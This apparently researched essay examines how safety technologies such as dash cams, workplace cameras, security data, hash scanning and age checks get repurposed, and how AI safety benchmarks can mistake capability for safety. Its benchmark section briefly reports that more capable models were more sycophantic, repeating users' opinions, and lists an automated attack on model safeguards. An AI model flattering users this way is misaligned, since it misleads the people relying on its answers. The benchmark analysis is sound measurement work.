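Newer dashboard cameras use AI to recognise risky driving as it happens. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023, revised October 2025) tested models from Motive, Samsara and Lytx by how often each produced a successful alert for six types of event. The results can help a fleet choose between cameras, because an alarm that misses most drowsy drivers can't do much good. But the tests measure whether the camera detects a problem, and a safety benefit also requires the driver to respond. The uncertain result for warning lights is a reason not to assume that drivers will.

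A trial of the van camera could randomly assign vans to three groups: the alarm alone, the alarm with coaching, and the alarm with coaching and pace scores. The researchers should count crashes and use their own equipment to count near-crashes, because the vendor's software may count only the events it was built to reduce. The trial would show how much coaching adds to the alarm's effect on safety and whether pace scores reduce that benefit.

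### The employers' case

Employers have strong reasons to try monitoring while the evidence is incomplete. Work-related road incidents killed 1,270 people in the United States in 2019, according to NIOSH, and motor vehicle crashes are the leading cause of death at work there. Some monitored workers also see benefits. In *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a study of truck driver fatigue, 33 participants described how electronic monitors and work diaries may help drivers rest and follow the rules. The diaries, for example, warn drivers when a required break is approaching. None of the participants raised privacy concerns, perhaps because they knew the risks of fatigue and thought the monitoring was worth the loss of privacy. This is weaker evidence of acceptance because the interviewers did not ask them directly about privacy.

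Another argument for monitoring is that an employer can use the data to change the job and not just the worker's behavior. At Nissan's factory in Canton, Mississippi, for example, cameras and software track workers' joints and body angles on the assembly line, according to Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* (August 2026). The software flags workers who bend too far, hold an awkward position too long or depart from the preferred sequence of steps. Managers and engineers can then coach the worker, change which jobs they do or modify the workstation.

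Nissan compares each worker with a "golden cycle", its ideal way of doing the job, which covers both how long the task should take and how the worker should move. The system therefore monitors productivity as well as safety. Process engineer Chi Amaechi said Nissan first investigated it for training and manufacturing efficiency, and only later discovered that it could identify harmful movements. Safety can't explain Nissan's initial interest, but it may be a sincere reason for expanding the system now. Because Nissan has been open about this history, the charge that safety is a pretext looks weak.

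The company credits the technology with contributing to about $34 million in safety and health-related savings at Canton. That figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from the cameras. It also doesn't measure injuries avoided, since an employer's costs can fall when fewer injured workers make successful claims. Nissan could still produce better evidence by comparing injury rates at stations with cameras to rates at stations waiting for them, because it has not finished installing the system at Canton and intends to extend it to its plant in Smyrna, Tennessee.

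How Nissan uses the time data matters too. Reinhold and colleagues explain that rushing leads to awkward postures and repetitive movements, and that a fast pace gives muscles less time to recover. If Nissan used the golden cycle to speed up the line, it could cause the kind of strain that its posture alerts are meant to catch. Rebuilding a station so that nobody had to twist would benefit workers, regardless of why the company first wanted the cameras.

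Amazon's delivery drivers face both cameras and heavy delivery schedules. The coaching studies suggest that driving may improve if managers review clips with drivers constructively. The logging study suggests that some drivers may make up lost time off camera, for example by skipping breaks or running between the van and the door. Amazon could test this by publishing injuries on foot alongside collisions and by comparing routes with different workloads.

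Amazon's monitoring in its French warehouses is harder for employers to defend. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, largely over the data it collected from workers' handheld scanners. One indicator flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded gaps in scanning of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded shorter gaps. Amazon defended such systems as an industry standard necessary for safety, quality and efficiency, and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

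The stated purposes fit some of the indicators better than others. A warning against scanning too fast could plausibly prevent mistakes and perhaps some injuries. A gap in scanning might mean a worker has collapsed, but a supervisor would need to know that immediately, and Amazon kept the data for 31 days. The CNIL accepted that running a warehouse requires detailed scanner data, but it objected to measuring interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every short break.

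### What workers report

Workers' clearest complaint is that monitoring can itself harm their health. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *AI Workplace Surveillance*, a policy brief from the University of California, Riverside, lists higher stress, pressure to meet quotas and fear of discipline among the effects workers describe. It finds that the technology has an especially strong impact in transport and logistics. Reinhold and colleagues describe an electronic leader board that managers at Disney resorts put up to track the laundry staff's performance. Workers, who called it "the electronic whip", struggled to keep up and began skipping bathroom breaks.

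In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations released *Bossware Comes to California*, which compiles 25 California workers' first-hand accounts of monitoring in fields such as healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning (Lansing, 2026, *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). Some described losing their jobs without knowing whom they could ask for a review. The coalition also argues that algorithms push people to work at unrealistic speeds that endanger their physical and mental health. If so, an evaluator should count that harm against the system's safety benefit rather than treat it as a separate privacy complaint.

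Twenty-five accounts can show that a practice exists and what it is like for the people subject to it, but not how common it is. The coalition also campaigns for stricter rules, which gives it a reason to highlight bad cases, just as vendors have a reason to highlight good ones. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of its member organisations, told Lansing that employers use these tools to deskill workers and move towards a "workerless future". The accounts are weak evidence for that claim about motive. Nissan denies that its cameras are meant to eliminate jobs, although it is cutting jobs elsewhere as part of its turnaround plan.

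Some workers worry about the people they serve. Pa Vue is a nurse who assesses callers' symptoms by telephone for the health provider Kaiser Permanente. She objects to the AI software that runs in the background of her calls because she considers it untested and unregulated, according to KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026). A nurse in her job listens for signs of a heart attack or stroke, so software that distracted or hurried her could harm a patient.

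### Keeping safety data out of discipline

A rule that hid all footage from supervisors would protect drivers from unfair discipline but prevent the coaching that worked. A narrower rule would let supervisors use the footage for coaching but not for discipline. This is compatible with NIOSH's advice that coaching be positive and instructive. But Bell and colleagues did not compare coaching with and without the threat of discipline. Drivers may improve partly because they fear for their jobs, or they may learn more when they can discuss a mistake without that fear.

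The rule needs exceptions, because a driver who keeps texting after several coaching sessions endangers other people and the company must be able to act. The rule could list the few offences for which managers may use footage, and require them to show the driver the full clip.

Union contracts are well suited to this level of detail. A contract can name the device, the data it may collect, who may see the data and when the company must delete it. If the company breaks the agreement, the union can file a grievance and ask an arbitrator to order the release of records that a single driver would struggle to get. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on a survey of unionised workers about their experience with such provisions. The main limitation is that these contracts don't protect workers at companies without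 a union.

Legislators can protect those workers by restricting what data employers collect. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* recommends that employers collect only the data they need to run their main operations, obey the law and protect workers' health and safety. The allowance for main operations may be too broad to help much, since a parcel company could say counting stops per hour is central to its business.

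### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on AI at work, including SB 947 on automated discipline, AB 1331 on surveillance in bathrooms and AB 1883 on emotion and brain data. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

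From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will prohibit employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must tell the worker in writing. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows that person to use the same data that produced the automated result, which could make the check weak. If the van camera mistook a glance at a mirror for distraction, a manager who watched the clip would probably notice, but one who looked only at the weekly count would repeat the error.

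Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, State Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised independent verification and a ban on systems that use personal information to predict what workers will do. The final law has a narrower ban on prediction, which forbids employers from predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it. Drafts also entitled workers to a copy of their data from the last 12 months, as CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows, but the enacted version requires only a description.

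SB 947 does not distinguish safety data from productivity data, and it has no general exception for safety. An employer may discipline a driver for too many drowsiness alarms or too few stops per hour, as long as a person corroborates the decision. The law probably doesn't prevent a dispatcher from taking a drowsy driver off the road immediately, since a rest break is not ordinarily discipline. Because employers hold most of the evidence, the law also gives them a burden of proof. Once it has been shown in a legal action that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on that system or that it followed the rules.

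A union contract can replace these rules with its own if it explicitly waives the law, sets out wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union could negotiate the coaching-only rule that the law lacks this way.

AB 1331 bans surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms and gives them the right to leave monitoring devices outside. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), an employer may still require workers to carry a badge or personal alarm into the bathroom for safety, if it doesn't detect or record audio or video and has no built-in AI. Because this exception depends on what the device can do, an inspector can check those conditions without working out the employer's motive. But the law also lets employers check devices for a worker's entry to and exit from the bathroom, which might be enough to time each visit.

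An earlier draft of the bill also covered break rooms but allowed limited use of video cameras there for worker safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Fisher Phillips objected in *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers* that the bill would force companies to disable critical security and compliance tools in some places and at some times. The final version avoids much of that conflict by leaving out break rooms.

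AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the prohibited uses. This clause could mean either that safety is an exception to the ban, or only that safety tools remain legal if they don't infer emotions or collect neural data.

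The difference matters for a device such as Wenco's SmartCap, which detects fatigue from brain activity. If it uses AI to collect that data, AB 1883 would ban it in California workplaces under the second reading, however many accidents it prevented. Under the first, AB 1883 would allow it, and would also let an employer infer emotions by citing safety. Unlike the EU's exception for emotion inference, AB 1883 neither requires the employer to show that the monitoring is necessary nor forbids reusing the results to assess performance.

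## Content moderation and age checks: when safety tools and data serve other ends

Online platforms check accounts, scan uploads and estimate people's ages to protect users. The tools and data they build for this can also help them sell advertising, train AI models and launch new products. Some platforms combined safety with these other uses from the start, while others added a use after people had accepted the system as a safety measure.

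### What counts as function creep

Critics often call a later addition function creep, usually without explaining what is wrong with it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications use the term each year, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as a change that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". What changes is the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, his term for the job people expect the system to do. Function creep turns that job into a different kind of job without people noticing how much has changed.

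New uses are common and often welcome, so the definition has to leave room for innovation. The difference, according to a summary of Koops's talk in Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, is that with function creep nobody has sufficiently acknowledged that the change is transformative and needs discussion. Three changes to the van camera show where the lines fall:

- Innovation: the vendor improves the alarm so that it also recognises drowsy drivers who wear sunglasses.
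- Planned second use: before installing the cameras, the company tells drivers that it will also use footage to contest false crash claims.
- Function creep: after a year, managers quietly start looking at alarm counts when they decide whom to promote.

A planned second use can still be objectionable, but drivers can argue about it before the company installs the cameras. If the company had always intended to use the alarm counts to decide promotions and had hidden this, the problem would be deception rather than a change in its plans for the system.

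Function creep can also do some good. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) describe a DNA database that Danish police set up in 2000 to investigate serious crimes such as homicide and sexual assault. The law did not let police register burglars, but it did let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. Officers on the island of Bornholm began collecting cigarette ends and soft-drink bottles that burglars left behind, and caught a man they eventually charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all the other profiles combined. Catching burglars was a benefit, but legislators debated the new purpose only once it had become normal. Most districts had already adopted the practice when parliament allowed police to register burglars in 2005.

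Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that the term makes repurposing sound like an exception, even though companies build systems such as face recognition to be repurposed. This is a good reason to ask about later uses before approving a system. But Koops's distinction remains useful, because a company that expects to add functions can still tell people when it does.

### Security data that reached advertisers

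From 2013, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts. It used them to send login codes, help people who had forgotten their passwords, and check users whose accounts showed suspicious activity. It also used them to sell advertising, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022). The data flowed in four steps:

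1. A user gave Twitter a phone number in response to a security prompt.
2. An advertiser uploaded a list of its customers' phone numbers, or imported a marketing list from a data broker.
3. Twitter matched the list against the numbers it held.
4. The advertiser could then target the matching users on Twitter.

About 2 million Twitter users gave a phone number for two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password. Another 37 million gave a phone number or email address for account recovery, and 104 million gave one when Twitter asked them to re-authenticate. The last group had the least choice, because Twitter could withhold full access to their accounts until they complied.

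The dates suggest that deception describes this case better than function creep, the label people often give it. Twitter began matching email addresses for advertisers in January 2014 and phone numbers in September 2014. The 104 million and 37 million figures count from September 2014 and June 2015, so nearly all of these users answered a security prompt when the advertising use already existed. Twitter said it had mistakenly incorporated the data into its advertising platform, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*. If so, nobody planned the second use, but users were still misinformed about it.

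Twitter settled in May 2022 without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) imposed a $150 million penalty, about one dollar per affected user. It barred Twitter from using for advertising the security data it had already collected, and required it to offer secure logins that didn't need a phone number.

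The security function could easily be separated from the advertising, because a login code works just as well when advertisers can't match the phone number it goes to. Advertising brought in $2.99 billion of Twitter's $3.4 billion revenue in 2019, so the company could argue that advertising paid for the whole service. That doesn't show that account security depended on using people's security phone numbers for advertising. The practice may have made accounts less safe by giving people a reason to refuse two-factor authentication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case with the Department of Justice, warned other companies not to make people give up their privacy for this protection.

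### YouTube's face-matching tool

In YouTube's likeness detection, the safety function and the data are more closely connected. The tool looks for AI-altered videos of people who have enrolled, so they can ask for the videos to be removed. To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a mathematical template of their face. The software has to scan every face in new uploads, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that don't match and cannot use it to identify anyone else.

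The dispute concerns what else Google, which owns YouTube, could do with the templates. The sign-up process referred to Google's privacy policy, which allows the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. In CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025), critics warned that this made future misuse possible. YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. It promised to consider making the wording clearer, but did not promise to consider changing the policy.

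Two of the named critics, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, run companies that sell likeness protection, so they benefit if creators distrust YouTube's free tool. Their reading of the policy could still be right, and an evaluator can assess the wording without trusting either side. Broad wording lets a company change its practice without asking for new permission.

YouTube now separates the uses more clearly. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), enrolment does not authorise model training, and YouTube asks separately whether it may use a person's face and voice templates to build better detectors. Someone can therefore get the protection and refuse the other use. Training a better detector also serves safety, unlike training a video generator, which YouTube says would require the person's consent.

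YouTube has since expanded the tool. Since August 2026, enrolled people have been able to file a claim that blocks a video completely, and the uploader can dispute it, for example because the video is a parody. In September YouTube added voice matching, Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. In December it extended detection to AI-simulated singing voices, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

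Matching voices looks like innovation, because YouTube announced it and it protects the same people from the same kind of harm. Blocking videos is a bigger change, since a politician could use a claim to keep a critical video offline while the uploader disputes it. In 2025, YouTube was exploring ways for creators to earn money when others use their likeness. If it offered this, the templates collected to stop impersonation could support a licensing business. Creators might welcome the income, but YouTube should ask for their consent again.

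### Scanning for images on a list

Online services have a strong safety rationale for finding images of child sexual abuse, because each new copy can harm the child again. For images that investigators have already identified, a service can use *hash matching*:

1. A child-protection organisation confirms that an image shows abuse.
2. Software turns the image into a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint. A *perceptual hash* stays nearly the same if someone resizes or compresses the image.
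3. The organisation gives online services a list of hashes, so that they don't need the images themselves.
4. When a user uploads or sends a picture, the service computes its hash and compares it with the list.
5. A person usually reviews a match before the service reports it to the authorities.

The list determines what the system looks for. The same software could find copies of a banned political poster if someone added its hash.

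A service that can read users' files can run this check on its own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender and recipient can read the content. *Client-side scanning* instead checks files on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would check photos on users' phones before they uploaded them to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo with an unreadable list of hashes and attach an encrypted record of the result. Apple could open the records only after an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then check the images and report confirmed abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

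Apple promised to refuse any government request to search for other material. It also planned to use only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. It postponed the system in September 2021 after widespread criticism and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, Apple itself argued that scanning for one type of content could enable bulk surveillance.

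The fullest statement of that objection is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and other security and cryptography researchers. They argue that client-side scanning is in effect bulk interception, spread across everyone's devices. Users can't read the list of material the software searches for, so they can't tell what it covers. Once the software is on every phone, a government only has to make the company change that list, rather than build a surveillance system. The researchers also warn that attackers could alter abuse images to avoid a match, or create harmless-looking pictures that trigger one.

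Child-protection groups dispute how invasive the method is. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove abuse images, argues that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net community's guide to the EU negotiations, summarises this argument. A matching system does reveal less than a person reading messages would, because it detects only images on a list of known ones.

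Both sides could accept that description and still disagree about how likely the list is to grow. Matching has already spread to terrorist images and videos, for which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared hash database in 2016. The companies did this openly and kept the database separate from the lists of child abuse images, which fits planned expansion better than function creep. But it shows that companies can apply the method to a new subject with little technical work. Apple's two-organisation rule would have made secret additions harder. It would have protected less against governments that agreed on an addition, or against a law that changed the rule.

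### Where EU law stands

A temporary law, Regulation 2026/1881, allows companies to voluntarily scan messages in the EU that are not end-to-end encrypted until 3 April 2028. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) gives Outlook, Gmail and Instagram as examples of services that can use this permission.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, widely known as "Chat Control". They have provisionally excluded the scanning of encrypted content, which was part of the European Commission's original 2022 proposal, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the English edition of the anoni.net guide. The final text could still change.

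The main dispute is now about how far voluntary scanning may go. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 records that at least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images not on any list, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Others would exclude grooming or allow only known images. The European Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users, with prior approval. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants a judge to give that approval.

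Extending detection to new abuse images or grooming would change how the system works. A matching program checks whether a picture is on a list, while a program that looks for new abuse or grooming has to estimate whether a picture shows abuse or a conversation is grooming. It could find children whose abuse no one has yet discovered, which matching can't do, but it is also more likely to flag a family's beach photo or a teenager's joke. The change would be transformative, but it isn't function creep by Koops's definition because governments are debating it in advance.

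The evidence on benefits is incomplete. At the talks, Spain's representative said a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That shows a serious problem on one unencrypted service, but not how many more children would be protected by scanning private messages. Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, points out that the Commission's own evaluation of voluntary scanning did not clearly establish whether mass scanning is proportionate. The Commission replies that legal uncertainty has kept some companies from scanning throughout the EU, which would make past results a poor guide to what permanent rules could achieve.

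Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. National ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next round of talks with Parliament is scheduled for 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary law stays in force until 2028.

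### Age checks as a licence for new products

An age check can both protect children and remove the main objection to a product for adults. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to predict which ChatGPT users were under 18 and give them a more restricted version. Users whose age was unclear would be treated as minors. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as it expanded its age checks.

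OpenAI then postponed adult content to early 2026, partly to improve age prediction. In January 2026, it began using age prediction in ChatGPT without releasing the adult content. The system estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and the user's stated age. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company. In March, OpenAI postponed adult content again, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely.

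OpenAI gave no error rates when it launched the system. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the system had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. If a million minors used the service with no age check, all of them would get the adult version. An age check with a 12% error rate would move 880,000 of them to the restricted version, a large improvement even though it would miss 120,000.

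If the company then adds erotica to the adult version, those 120,000 minors can get material that the service previously refused to everyone. The addition makes children less safe, although the age check works as well as before. A company could overlook this if it compared the finished product with a service that had no age check. An error rate that is acceptable when the check only adds protection can be too high when the check is used to justify selling something riskier.

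OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more uncertain users as children, but then more adults would have to prove their age. If nine million adults used the service, misclassifying another 1% of them would force 90,000 more people to send a selfie or lose access. Adult content might also weaken the company's incentive to check ages strictly, since a strict check would turn away customers. An independent test at a fixed error limit would be better evidence that the system was ready than the company's own statement.

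There is a reasonable case for using age checks this way. Adults have a legitimate interest in reading and writing fiction about sex, and a company that can't tell them from children has to restrict everyone. Income from adult users might also pay for better checks. OpenAI launched its age check in January, before it had adult content to sell, which counts against the idea that child safety was only a pretext. We still can't tell from the launch what the company would have built if it had never planned such a product.

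### The EU's purpose limitation rule

Under the principle of *purpose limitation* in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A second use of data doesn't have to be identical to the first. Unless the person has consented to the new use or a suitable law permits it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the company to consider five factors. The table applies them to Twitter's advertising and to a hypothetical plan to use clips of drowsy drivers to improve the van camera's alarm.

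| Factor | Security phone numbers used for advertising | Alarm clips used to improve the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, because advertising doesn't protect an account | Close, because both uses help to wake drowsy drivers |
| Context of collection | Users were answering a security prompt | Drivers might expect it, but they depend on their employer |
| Nature of the data | A contact detail that can connect records held by different companies | Video of faces, which may reveal health problems |
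| Possible consequences | Unwanted advertising and less trust in security prompts | Small if managers never see the clips, serious if they do |
| Safeguards | Scrambling the numbers would hide them from staff but still allow matching | The vendor could blur faces and delete clips after training |

The advertising would probably fail this test, while the alarm clips might well pass. The factors have no fixed weights, so the company has to make a judgement that a regulator or court can review. Even when the two purposes are closely related, a company usually needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process special category data, such as a face template used to identify someone.

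Von Grafenstein, in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*, argues that the principle protects individuals' autonomy while leaving companies room to innovate. The compatibility test supports this view, because it lets a vendor improve an alarm without treating every improvement as a new project. But the test works only if the original purpose was specific, since a company that collects data "to improve our services" can claim that almost any use is compatible. Kornweitz adds that it is often unclear who decides what counts as compatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can have mandates broad enough to override the principle.

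The US case against Twitter rested mainly on deception. The FTC's position is that a company can't correct a misleading prompt with a disclosure buried in its privacy policy, so a company that stated the advertising use clearly in the prompt might have complied. Twitter's settlement reflects this focus on deception. It bans Twitter from using security data that users gave before the order for advertising, but for later data it mainly requires Twitter not to mislead users. The complaint also included a claim closer to the European rule, because Twitter had promised to follow the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that prohibited uses incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected.

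### Which limits last

A company can easily promise to limit how it later uses people's data, but keeping that promise may be expensive. Twitter was already under a 2011 FTC order not to misrepresent how it protected users' contact details when, according to the complaint, it misled more than 140 million users. The penalty shows that breaking a legally binding promise can have consequences, but it came years after Twitter began using the contact details for advertising.

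*Separate storage* could have prevented the mistake that Twitter described. If the company had kept phone numbers collected for security in a database that its advertising software could not query, nobody could have used them for advertising by accident. But the same company controls both databases and can connect them later, so separation works better when connecting them requires approval from someone outside the advertising team and leaves a record that an auditor can inspect.

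*Technical limits* can restrict a company more than its policy does. Apple's design would have prevented the company from opening any records until an account had about 30 matches. But a company that writes the software can usually change the limit in an update. Some researchers propose AI systems for police that stop when a new use of data might be incompatible with the original purpose and wait for a person to decide. Kornweitz warns that stopping can also do harm, for example when an office won't issue someone a document until the system has processed their data.

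*Deletion* gives the strongest protection, since a company can't reuse or leak data it no longer has. In 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. A service that needs to know only whether someone is an adult could keep that answer and delete the photo. YouTube, however, needs to keep a face template to find new matches. It keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signs in, so someone who signs in regularly must turn the feature off to have it deleted.

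An *expiry date* means someone has to decide whether to continue a measure. The EU first allowed voluntary message scanning in 2021 under a three-year law, which it later extended to April 2026. The permission then lapsed until July, when the EU restored it until 2028. The deadlines forced legislators to reconsider, but repeated extensions can also turn a temporary measure into a lasting one, especially if legislators have to vote before they know whether the scanning works.

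*Outside audits* can show whether a company is following the other limits. Twitter's settlement requires an independent assessment every two years for 20 years, and the assessor may not rely mainly on statements by management. The 2011 order also required regular outside assessments, but the advertising use continued anyway. An auditor who checks only whether hackers can reach a database may miss how the company's own advertising team uses it. The audit has to cover every internal use of the data, and it should start soon after a system changes, because misuse could otherwise continue for two years before the next assessment.

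Legislators and companies can also weaken the limits without changing the stated purpose. Naarttijärvi (2022) calls these changes "safeguard rollbacks" in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*. When Sweden allowed its signals intelligence agency to monitor internet cables in 2008, it did not let the police direct the searches. In 2013 it gave that power to the security service and part of the national police, but barred them from receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government found this restriction impractical and in 2019 replaced it with a ban on using the intelligence in such investigations. Each change had a practical justification, because safeguards against misuse sometimes block useful searches too.

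## Telling safety gains from capability gains in AI models

An evaluator can test the van camera's alarm with the pace scores switched off. Most general AI models have no such switch, because they use the same weights for everything. A company that calls its new model safer usually cites *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. But a model can do better on a safety benchmark just because it is better at answering questions.

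The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions about common misconceptions. A company that trains a larger model on more data can expect a higher score, because the model will know more facts. If the company then presents the higher score as progress on safety, it is safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with *differential safety progress*, which improves a model's safety properties more than its other properties.

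Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. The score did rise, and the new model's users will hear fewer myths. Similarly, a company's vans may crash less because its route-planning software lets them drive fewer miles. In both cases the benefit is real, but no safety measure produced it. Some of the causes Ren and colleagues list are fairly innocent, such as researchers describing their work as safety research to win a grant, or people assuming that anything a safety team publishes must be about safety.

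### Calculating a capability correlation

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, devised a way to find out which safety benchmarks mostly track general capability:

1. Give the same models a set of ordinary capability benchmarks. The researchers used 12, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Put the results in a table, or matrix, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*.
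2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation: zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − meanⱼ) / sdⱼ.
3. Find the *first principal component*. This is the set of weights, w₁ to w₁₂, whose squares add up to 1 and whose weighted sum of scores varies most from model to model.
4. Use these weights to give each model a single capability score: Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ,₁₂.
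5. Give the same models a safety benchmark, reversing the scale if necessary so that a higher score always means safer.
6. Compare the models' order on capability with their order on safety, using Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The result is the benchmark's *capability correlation*. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and match for the other, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for exactly opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

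The weights in step 3 favour benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones, but one of the researchers, who posts as adamk, suspects that a simple average would give very similar results (discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, by adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers also ranked models by the computation used to train them. Where necessary, they estimated this as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (the pieces of text the model learned from). If a safety score rises with computation too, the result can't be due merely to their choice of capability benchmarks.

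### Results from 2024

The main analysis covered 26 chat models with published weights. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in their capability scores, so one number captured most of the differences between them. Models such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 are long out of date, so the correlations are best read as describing that generation.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Capability correlation |
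|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge prefers its answers | 78.7% |
| GCG | It resists an automatically generated attack on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

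For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS therefore ranked these models much as a general exam would. Correlations with training computation were similar, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 83.1% for TruthfulQA. About half of the safety benchmarks had high capability correlations.

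ETHICS tests whether a model can identify the right thing to do, which takes knowledge and careful reading, but a model can know what is right and still not do it. Sycophancy tests measure what a model does when a user has a strong opinion, and more capable models did worse on them. The researchers warn against treating this distinction between knowledge and behaviour as a rule, because plausible arguments often failed to predict their results. For example, researchers class both GCG and an older test called ANLI as tests of resistance to adversarial inputs, but ANLI had a capability correlation of 81.5%.

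A model that knows more biology usually knows more of the dangerous parts, and that knowledge worsens its score on WMDP's biosecurity test. More capable models therefore tend to score worse, which makes an accidental improvement less likely. If a company's new model is more capable than its last one but scores better on WMDP, the company has probably done something specific to cause it.

### One property, two measures

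Calibration is one safety property that researchers can measure well or badly. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. This matters for safety because it helps people know when to check an answer.

A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model states and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. For the confidence a model places in its chosen answers, the score splits into two parts:

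Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

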